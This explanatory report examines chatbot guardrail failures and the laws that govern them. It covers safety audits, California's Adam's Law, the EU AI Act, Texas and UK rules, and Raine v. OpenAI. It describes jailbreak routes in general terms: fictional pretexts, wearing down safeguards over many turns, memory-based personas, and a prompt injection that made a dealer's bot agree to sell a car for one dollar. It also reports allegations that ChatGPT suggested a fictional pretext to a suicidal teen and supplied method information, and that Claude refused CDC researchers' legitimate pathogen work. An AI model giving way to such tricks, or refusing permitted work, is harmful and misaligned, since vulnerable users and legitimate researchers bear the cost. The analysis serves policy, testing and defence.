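After *Fake Friend* appeared, OpenAI said it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*. GPT-5 came out the same month, and OpenAI described it as safer. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU online-safety service, reports that a retest with the same questions suggested it was less safe. GPT-5 came out so soon after the audit that the retest can't show whether OpenAI had tried to fix the specific failures the audit had found.

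The campaign group has since widened its testing. Steel and colleagues report that for its 2026 study *Killer Apps*, the group used accounts with a stated age of 13 to ask ten AI platforms about planning violence, and that eight regularly helped.

Unit 42 withheld the names of the 17 products it audited to avoid giving false impressions of particular companies. That is considerate towards the companies, but outsiders cannot look for a reply or a fix, and customers cannot tell whether a product they use was in the audit.

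The Next Web reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts and has also added safeguards to GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, which it rates as high-risk in biology and chemistry.

Stricter safeguards can also block legitimate requests, and none of the four audits measured these false refusals. During a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens. Steel and colleagues left false refusals out on purpose. They argue that a company will fix a chatbot that refuses too much because it loses customers, but that a company rarely loses money when its chatbot harms someone. This argument may hold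 for a general assistant with many competitors, but it is less convincing for a pharmacy's chatbot, because customers can't easily take a prescription question to a rival's.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

The auditors all had reasons to prefer an alarming result. Unit 42 advertises Palo Alto Networks' products after presenting its findings, though it also says most models are safe when people use them responsibly. Cisco sells AI security tools, and Conley and Chang suggest buyers commission independent multi-turn tests. In *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate calls for comprehensive regulation of AI companies. Steel and colleagues have nothing to sell, but they present their results as support for the Canadian bill.

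The failure rate an audit reports depends largely on which questions the auditor chooses, though that doesn't make the numbers false. OpenAI's models failed 12% to 25% of the time in Cisco's multi-turn tests and 62% of the time through the API in the McGill audit. Neither figure is the "true" failure rate of ChatGPT, because the tests used different questions, attackers and standards for success, as well as somewhat different models.

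Comparisons between companies are more reliable. Cisco and the McGill researchers both found Claude hard to break and Gemini easy, despite their different methods and interests. FAR.AI found the same order for newer Claude and Gemini models when it searched for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's ranking varies more between audits, so a buyer would need to test the exact model.

Audits also can't establish how many real users behave like the auditor. A 13-year-old in distress may not work through 20 prepared questions, and a parent with a feverish child won't use a language model to plan the conversation. Logs show what real people want and how they ask for it, but the exposed logs leave out most of the people the chatbot refused.

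An operator can estimate its bot's breach rate better than any of these outsiders, because its logs contain the refusals as well as the failures. Suppose the pharmacy's bot has 2,000 conversations a month that mention a medicine. Two pharmacists read a random sample of 300 and find personal dosing advice in six. The estimated breach rate is 2%, or 40 conversations a month, and with 95% confidence the true number is between about 15 and 86. The sample has to include conversations that no filter flagged and no customer complained about, since a parent who got the dose they wanted has little reason to report it.

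## Statutes and official guidance on chatbots that users try to trick

If the pharmacy's sample is typical, its bot gives personal dosing advice about 40 times a month. Whether each instance breaks the law depends on what the law requires.

Some rules require a result, for example that nobody without a licence advises a patient on a dose. Under such a rule all 40 replies count, and it is no defence that the customer tricked the bot. Other rules require reasonable measures to prevent the advice. One successful jailbreak then proves little by itself, though it may be evidence of poor measures, especially if the trick was well known and nobody had tested for it. A rule can also require a documented process, such as a written protocol, a risk assessment or an audit. Compliance then depends on whether the operator carried out and documented that process, not on how often the chatbot fails.

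### California's Adam's Law

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have let companies offer companion chatbots to minors only if the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), he warned that it could unintentionally lead to a total ban. The UK AI Security Institute's findings support his concern. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and a developer who knows this can hardly claim that its own chatbot is incapable of failing.

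On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a replacement, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service, so it doesn't cover the pharmacy's bot. The exemption might no longer apply if the chain gave the bot a personality and let it chat with customers about their lives.

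The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists four "covered harms" to a child: reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, so an operator's responsibility for physical or psychological harm resulting from one depends largely on whether the operator could have foreseen that harm. Common tricks are easy to foresee. No operator could plausibly claim in 2027 that it didn't foresee a child saying the information was for a presentation, the excuse that worked in the *Fake Friend* audit. A disguise that takes a specialist 30 hours to find is harder to foresee, and few children will find it.

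Operators that admit children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of conduct towards them, including encouraging self-harm or drug use, trying to diagnose or treat the child, simulating romantic interest, and claiming to be human. *SB 1119*, a July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier draft as requiring "measures that prevent" such conduct, which is much closer to demanding a result than "reasonable measures" is. The final text also limits the crisis protocol to "material" risks, whereas the draft covered any risk. A coalition of trade associations had opposed the draft as too prescriptive. OpenAI supports the enacted law, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*.

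Under the final wording, a child talking a chatbot into forbidden conduct does not by itself prove a breach. A breach depends on what the operator did and knew beforehand, including whether anyone had tested conversations of more than one message or reported the trick. The law requires a mechanism for outsiders to report child-safety incidents directly to the operator, and each report makes it harder for the operator to claim that the next failure of the same kind was unexpected.

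Some of the 14 items are hard to apply to roleplay. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot to play a sea captain, and the captain insists that he is human. The law has no general exception for fiction, so a court would have to decide whether the chatbot claimed to be human or only spoke a character's line. Operators may prefer to refuse the scene, even though this would lead to more false refusals.

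#### Risk assessments and benchmarks

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must write a risk assessment that summarises its evaluations of each covered harm. The enacted text ties these assessments to releases, although Biometric Update describes them as annual. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance, so an edit to the system prompt could qualify.

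The assessment must cite the public benchmarks that the operator consulted and describe any other evaluations. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify running no others. This addresses a weakness of fixed lists of attacks, which make a guardrail look stronger than it is against people who adapt their attacks. But the clause doesn't require tests with adaptive attackers, long conversations or testers who write like teenagers, and it sets no standard for the justification. An operator might formally satisfy it by saying that it couldn't afford more tests, though a prosecutor could still argue that the resulting measures were unreasonable.

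The duty to mitigate has a similar gap. It applies to risks "identified in the risk assessment", so an operator that assesses risks less carefully has fewer to mitigate. The separate duty to prevent the 14 kinds of conduct limits this advantage, since it applies whatever the assessment found.

#### Memory and long conversations

The law treats memory as a danger to guardrails. When a chatbot carries material from one conversation into the next, a user can build a persona or a false claim over several days. Some of the hackers in Cisco Talos's logs used an assistant's memory this way.

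Operators must turn off this carrying-over, which the law calls persistent conversational memory, by default, and only a parent can turn it on. The rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can resume a stored conversation if the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The operator can apparently also give them memory by default if it has controls that provide "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its safety measures. Examples in the text include a control that stops memory from reviving topics the operator considers risky for children and a "research-backed" technical control, such as a limit on multi-turn conversations.

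Because of the word "effective", this clause comes closer to requiring a result than anything else in Adam's Law. An operator with sensible controls that didn't work would have a weaker defence here than under the duty to take reasonable measures. The law doesn't specify how to measure degradation. An operator could put the same forbidden requests to a fresh account and to one with a month of conversations behind it, then compare the failure rates. If the rate were 1% on the fresh account and 5% on the older one, it would be hard to call the controls effective.

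Children also face default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. These limits may reduce the gradual loss of safe behaviour in very long conversations, but they offer little protection against a deliberate attack, which may need only a few messages.

#### Age checks

Users can also get around a guardrail by lying about their age, which is much easier than a jailbreak. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly do the former by receiving an age bracket from the phone's operating system. For users who arrive through a web browser, the operator must meet a standard from California's social media law. Draft regulations under that law allow facial age estimation or identity document checks, but treat a user's own statement as insufficient.

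#### Audits

An independent auditor must examine each chatbot, or each set of comparable chatbots, every two years. The report must describe the operator's policies, its measures against covered harms and the testing that supports them. It doesn't have to state how often the guardrails fail, so an operator could pass with weak tests that are carefully documented. Operators must send the state's Attorney General a summary and publish a shorter one. The full report stays confidential, but the Attorney General can obtain it for cause and use it in enforcement.

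SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a companion bill about auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, so the second version probably applies. That version omits the lead auditor's certification under penalty of perjury and most of the rules on independence, because AB 1405 has its own. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 1 January 2029 and bars them from auditing a company in which they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. Existing chatbots need their first audit by the same date, so some operators may finish theirs before auditors have to register.

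Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit. A small companion app with weak guardrails must still follow the other rules, but nobody from outside will routinely check that it does.

#### Penalties and private suits

Public prosecutors can seek penalties that grow with the number of affected children. For each violation, the maximum per child is $5,000 if the operator was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally. The law doesn't define "affected child", and the definition could greatly change the maximum penalty. Suppose an app with 10,000 child users lacks reasonable measures, and 100 of those children receive forbidden replies. The maximum for one negligent violation is $500,000 if only those 100 count, but $50 million if all 10,000 do.

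Children and their parents can also sue, but only over actual harm caused by a violation of certain duties, including those covering the crisis protocol and the 14 kinds of conduct. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, which the law does not define, according to Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (2026). Besides the harmful reply itself, a family would therefore have to prove that the operator's measures were inadequate and that the inadequacy caused the harm. An operator that knows conversations with its chatbot led a child to serious self-harm must keep the relevant records for at least three years, which should help both sides establish how the child got the reply.

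### What remains of SB 243, and when the new duties start

California's earlier companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Adam's Law removes only SB 243's three duties to users the operator knows are minors: telling them they are talking to an AI, reminding them every three hours to take a break, and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

The rest of California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) still applies to users of all ages. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The operator may not let the chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains and publishes a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages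 or $1,000 per violation.

The protocol that SB 243 requires is mainly a documented process, so a single jailbreak that defeats it would not obviously violate the law. A plaintiff could argue that a protocol that fails whenever a user mentions a novel is not one "for preventing" the harmful content. The operator must also refer a user to crisis services when "the user expresses" suicidal thoughts. A distressed user may express those thoughts through a fictional character, and an operator that waits for a plain statement could miss them.

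From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count is a poor measure of the guardrail's reliability because it omits conversations in which the chatbot should have issued a referral but didn't.

| Duty under Adam's Law | What it demands | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Determine ages, or treat all users as children | A result, by prescribed methods | 1 January 2027 |
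| Risk assessment before release | Documented process | 1 July 2027 |
| Prevent 14 kinds of conduct | Reasonable measures | 1 July 2027 |
| Memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds | Effective guardrails | 1 July 2027 |
| Independent audit | Documented process | By 1 January 2029 for existing chatbots |

SB 243's three duties end on 1 January 2027, but their replacements start six months later. During those six months, neither law requires operators to guard against sexually explicit content or remind children to take breaks, though the crisis protocol still applies.

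### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, and its main rule on manipulation applies only to high-risk ones. Under Article 15, these must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article's text, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, requires them to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model produce errors.

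Jailbreaks and prompt injections both seem to fit that description. Indirect injections fit most easily, because whoever planted the text is plainly a third party. A customer who jailbreaks the bot is probably "unauthorised" too, since permission to chat doesn't include permission to override the rules. A lawyer could dispute this because the customer is allowed to use the bot.

Either way, a single successful attack doesn't prove a breach, because the article requires appropriate resilience, not immunity. Nobody has settled how much resilience is appropriate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on both high-risk systems and general models. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for when mitigation is appropriate and state of the art, with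 stricter controls for greater risks. Official technical standards should eventually supply more detail. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and that the bodies responsible had missed two deadlines for the set.

Few customer-service bots are high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit checks and health insurance pricing, and a separate route covers medical devices. A pharmacy bot that only quotes leaflets probably falls under neither. A bot designed to recommend doses might be a medical device, in which case Article 15 would eventually apply. The Act's rule on manipulation may therefore cover the dosing bot but not the leaflet bot, even when customers are trying to get around the leaflet bot's guardrail.

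#### Adversarial testing of the most capable models

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must carry out state-of-the-art evaluation, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks they find.

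Article 55 mostly regulates process, so a developer whose model has a jailbreak can still comply if it tests seriously and works to contain what it finds. A developer that doesn't test is in breach, even if it has found no jailbreaks. The testing covers large risks, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks, so it won't show the pharmacy whether the model it rents will follow a dosing rule.

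The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show compliance. Its safety chapter commits signatories to mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards can do that, and European Parliament Research notes that the Commission hasn't yet requested any for general models. Under *Article 55*, a developer that doesn't follow the code must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

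#### The new prohibition and circumvention

The EU provision that deals most directly with jailbreaks has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

The rule covers systems built to produce such output, and also some general-purpose ones. A provider breaks it if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. Typing a roleplay prompt into a chat window is not a technical modification, so providers have to guard against such prompts. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals presumably is one. The reproducibility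 requirement should exclude output that nobody can elicit again.

Under the regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable ways around them. Possible measures include refusal training, prompt guardrails and filters. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A provider may therefore not be in breach when a jailbreak first succeeds, but could well be if it leaves that jailbreak open after a report. A business also breaks the rule if it gets around the safeguards to make such material. Private individuals don't count as "deployers" under the Act, but criminal law may still apply to them.

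Breaches of the EU AI Act can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 on testing the most capable general models |
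| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of general models; chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate abuse material or non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The disclosure duty is the only one in this table that the pharmacy has to meet now. It can do so with a fixed label above the chat window, which customers' prompts can't remove.

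### Texas and the misuse of a system by others

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, focuses mainly on intent. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. A chatbot that gives such encouragement only because a user tricked it would rarely meet that test.

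The Act also gives companies two defences that bear on jailbreaks. A company isn't liable for another person's prohibited use of its system, or for a violation that it discovers through adversarial testing or red-teaming. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

Without the testing defence in the Texas Act, a company's lawyers might discourage red-teaming for fear that every failure in the report will become evidence against the company. Adam's Law has no comparable protection, so a Californian operator that records a weakness in its risk assessment and repairs it badly has created evidence for a plaintiff. But the Texas Act does little for someone harmed by a careless company. If a chatbot's guardrails are so weak that any teenager can get past them, the company may still have intended no harm, and the Act gives the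 teenager's family no right to sue.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute. Its Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services on which users share content with one another, search services and providers of pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, said in a 2024 open letter that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share on a platform, and chatbots that search the web. A chatbot that only talks with one person at a time could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by applying the Act's illegal content duties to all chatbot providers.

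Those duties mostly require proportionate measures and systems, so a provider hasn't necessarily breached them if a user gets one illegal reply out of its chatbot. Ofcom would look at whether the provider had assessed the risk and responded sensibly to it.

Official advice on prompt injection is not binding. It includes *AI Insights*, David C's warning for the National Cyber Security Centre, and a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI that the government published in January 2025. Such advice can still matter in a dispute about reasonable measures. Because the Centre has warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, an operator that let its bot cancel orders based on an unchecked message would find it hard to claim it did not know about the risk.

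### Legal protection for testers

Testing a chatbot's guardrails can be illegal. In Britain, making an indecent image of a child is a crime even if a computer generates it and no child was present. A tester who checks whether an image model will produce one commits the offence if the guardrail fails. Developers could examine training data or check that a filter blocks a request before any image exists, but they couldn't safely find out what the model would generate if the filter failed.

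In November 2025 the government proposed to remedy this by amending its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material under set conditions. A well-meaning volunteer who ran the same test without authorisation could still face prosecution.

The EU's new ban on abuse material also allows red-teaming, but with less secure protection. Its preamble lists legitimate testing among the activities the ban should not prevent, provided national law recognises a defence for acts done with proper authority, so testers have to check the law of each member state. They can avoid this problem more easily with intimate images of adults by using pictures of consenting colleagues, because the ban doesn't apply where the person depicted has given explicit consent.

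American federal law has no general exemption for red-teaming with child abuse material. For other tests, the main legal risks come from contracts and computer-misuse laws. Outsiders who pose as children or try to get past safeguards may break a chatbot's terms of use and lose their accounts. Those who trick a bot into opening someone else's records risk more, since a prosecutor could treat that as unauthorised access to a computer. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the federal computer-crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The department wrote it with conventional security flaws in mind, so it is unclear whether it covers someone who persuades a chatbot to give medical advice.

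For the pharmacy's own staff, written permission and a test copy of the bot remove most of these risks.

### Existing duties in health, finance and privacy

Older laws apply to chatbots without mentioning them, and some are stricter than the new ones. In health care, rules about who may practise often come closest to requiring a particular outcome. Illinois, for example, banned AI therapy in 2025, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The pharmacy's greatest legal risk probably comes from whatever local law reserves dosing advice for licensed staff. If that law makes the advice itself unlawful, evidence of good guardrails may reduce the penalty, but the pharmacy would still have broken the law.

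Financial rules cover both outcomes and the steps firms take to achieve them. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerages, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. One rule forbids misleading statements to customers, and another requires a system of supervision "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. If a customer tricks a brokerage's chatbot into promising a 10% return, the firm may have broken the first rule, but the incident may be little evidence of whether its supervision was reasonably designed.

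European privacy law mostly requires appropriate security measures. In December 2023, in a case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a leak to outsiders doesn't by itself prove that the measures were inadequate. But it put the burden of proof on the organisation that held the data. If a stranger talked a pharmacy's bot into revealing a neighbour's prescriptions, the pharmacy would have to show that its security had been appropriate. A server-side login would be much better evidence of that than an instruction in the system prompt.

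A leak can also trigger duties that apply regardless of fault. Under the EU's data protection rules, an organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. American health-privacy law likewise requires pharmacies to tell patients about many improper disclosures. A pharmacy that took every sensible precaution against prompt injection could still have to report a successful attack.

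### Voluntary commitments to the White House

The newest US federal controls on leading AI developers are promises by the companies. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

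These dates implement voluntary commitments made in September, so a company that misses one breaks no statute. The auditors would still be in place two years before California's first deadline. How well they can judge guardrails will depend on whether the January standards require them to attack the models or only to inspect the companies' procedures.

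## Incidents and lawsuits over bypassed guardrails

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, instructed its sales chatbot to accept anything the customer proposed and describe the deal as binding. The visitor then offered one dollar for a large new SUV, and the bot, which ran on an OpenAI model, agreed. The exchange spread online and the dealer took the bot down. The dealer did not sell a car at that price, and no court considered the matter.

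The incident shows that a direct prompt injection could bypass an operator's commercial rules with very little skill. The dealer did not necessarily owe anyone a car, however. A court would probably ask whether a reasonable buyer could have taken the reply as a genuine offer, and someone who had just dictated the bot's answers would struggle to argue that.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer without any attack. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked it about bereavement fares. It replied that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently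 misled Moffatt and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling holds a company to what its chatbot tells an honest customer, but it doesn't bind other courts. It also depended on Moffatt reasonably relying on the answer, which a customer who tricks a bot can't easily claim. The parent at the pharmacy is somewhere in between, because they may press the bot until it names a dose and then sincerely believe it's right.

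### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC set out the family's account of his conversations with ChatGPT in the *First Amended Complaint*. The account remains an allegation, and OpenAI denies responsibility.

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. His family alleges that ChatGPT sometimes suggested he seek help but kept the conversation going, gave him information about methods, advised him not to open up to his mother and offered to help him write a farewell note. By March 2025 he was allegedly using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day.

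The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. They say the software gave the last photograph he sent a self-harm score of 0%, despite months of context. If both claims are right, the software missed one danger, and the many it did detect triggered no protective response.

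#### Who suggested the fictional pretext

The dispute over circumvention concerns an exchange in March 2025. According to the family, when Adam asked about methods, ChatGPT replied that it could help if he was asking for writing or world-building, and that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked something more specific, ChatGPT at first gave crisis resources instead of answering. It answered after he said he was building a character.

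The family's lawyers argue that ChatGPT taught Adam how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI holds that Adam circumvented them. Both descriptions could be accurate, based on the messages Edelson PC quotes. Adam gave an apparently untrue reason that ChatGPT had just presented as acceptable. ChatGPT also had his earlier messages about suicide, which made his reason much less believable than it would have been from a stranger.

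Mentioning acceptable reasons in a refusal helps honest novelists, but it also lets everyone else learn what to claim. The pharmacy's bot would make the same mistake if it refused to give a dose and then offered to help with a story about one. Staff could check for this by reading the bot's refusals as well as counting them.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, arguing that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI said that Adam had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told the chatbot that people ignored his cries for help. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

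In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its guardrails, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

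The 100 referrals are evidence that a guardrail worked some of the time, but they don't show what ChatGPT wrote next. In the *Fake Friend* audit, warnings often came just before harmful answers, so a jury would need to see the full replies.

#### Long conversations and changed rules

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement saying its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules.

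The family's lawyers connect this to test results OpenAI published earlier that month. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions but 73.5% on tests with several turns. The second set may also have contained harder prompts, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. Both documents appeared after Adam's death. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time", which suggests it knew something earlier but doesn't show when.

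The lawyers nevertheless call degradation a distraction from their main allegation, that OpenAI deliberately removed a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. They say the rule was in OpenAI's 2022 guidelines. The *Model Spec* of May 2024 then told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" on mental health, and a revision in February 2025 moved self-harm from the disallowed subjects to a section about taking extra care.

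Their own quotations suggest a less dramatic change. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than all discussion of suicide, and the 2025 version still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. Continuing to talk to someone in distress can also be defended, since a flat refusal could leave them more alone. But whether OpenAI had already removed a firm rule matters for the misuse defence. OpenAI can argue that Adam wore down a rule that existed and gradually failed, but he had much less to get around if the rule was already gone.

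#### The state of the case in December 2026

*Raine* is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the order that followed a hearing on 30 January. The San Francisco Superior Court order (2026) also brings in suits from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but each family must still prove its own claims.

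The group of families suing OpenAI has kept growing, and they were still fighting the company in San Francisco when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

### Unforeseeable misuse or foreseeable use

A manufacturer can still be liable when someone misuses its product. Under California's standard jury instruction, a manufacturer that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable and should therefore be considered the sole cause of the harm. For example, speeding is a misuse of a car, but carmakers still have to expect crashes.

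A fictional pretext is hard to call extraordinary, because by April 2025 researchers had been publishing on roleplay jailbreaks for about two years, and OpenAI's own researchers had used the DAN persona as a training example. That work is better evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen than the *Fake Friend* audit, which came out four months after Adam's death.

When an attack takes specialist skill, the outcome of a lawsuit could depend on how broadly the court defines the harm that had to be foreseeable. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise sequence of events, which favours plaintiffs. But a skilled adult who deliberately defeats several safeguards will find it harder to blame the developer for what follows.

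Even if the use was foreseeable, the plaintiffs must show that the design was defective. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to justify it. A developer could point to the novelists, nurses and worried parents whose requests a stricter chatbot would refuse. The Raines argue that a safer design already existed, because ChatGPT firmly refused requests for copyrighted text.

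#### Terms of use

OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, but such terms may not bind the people who click through them. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, quoted in a KQED report on a case against the AI company xAI, calls courts "inconsistent on this issue" and says much depends on how the interface presents the terms. California law also lets minors cancel most contracts. Adam's parents are suing partly for their own loss, under a law that doesn't depend on any contract he made.

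The terms may also weaken OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable, because forbidding users to bypass its safeguards suggests that the company expected some to try. OpenAI could fairly reply that the ban was a sensible precaution, but a rule in the terms does little to stop a distressed teenager.

#### Causation

OpenAI points to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and to the people who he said had ignored him. The family's lawyers plead that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor", and they don't have to prove it was the only cause.

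Evidence that a user was already vulnerable can help either side. It makes other explanations for the death more plausible, but crisis guardrails exist for users already at risk. The jury would have to consider what would probably have happened if ChatGPT had refused and directed Adam to human help each time, and the chat logs can help answer that question but can't settle it.

#### Product status, Section 230 and free speech

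Strict liability applies to products and doesn't require proof of carelessness. The Raines call ChatGPT a mass-market product, while OpenAI argues in the Florida cases that it isn't a product. Even if OpenAI wins that point, some suits could still succeed, because negligence claims don't require a product.

The best-known early ruling came in 2025 in a family's suit against Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. The judge also treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design. The ruling only decided which claims could continue, so it did not establish that the design was defective.

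Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides, such as a user's forum post. *Wrongful Death Lawsuit Accuses ChatGPT Of Helping Plan FSU Mass Shooting* (Wood, 2026) describes the counterargument in the first Florida State suit, that OpenAI develops ChatGPT's answers itself. That seems right for most conversations. The protection might be stronger where a user pastes in a harmful text and gets the bot to repeat it, because the user supplied the content. Adam's family says he supplied questions and a pretext but not the answers.

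Social media cases offer plaintiffs another legal argument. On 9 June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge's finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot. Its memory and its failure to end a conversation are design features, but much of the harm alleged in *Raine* came from the chatbot's words.

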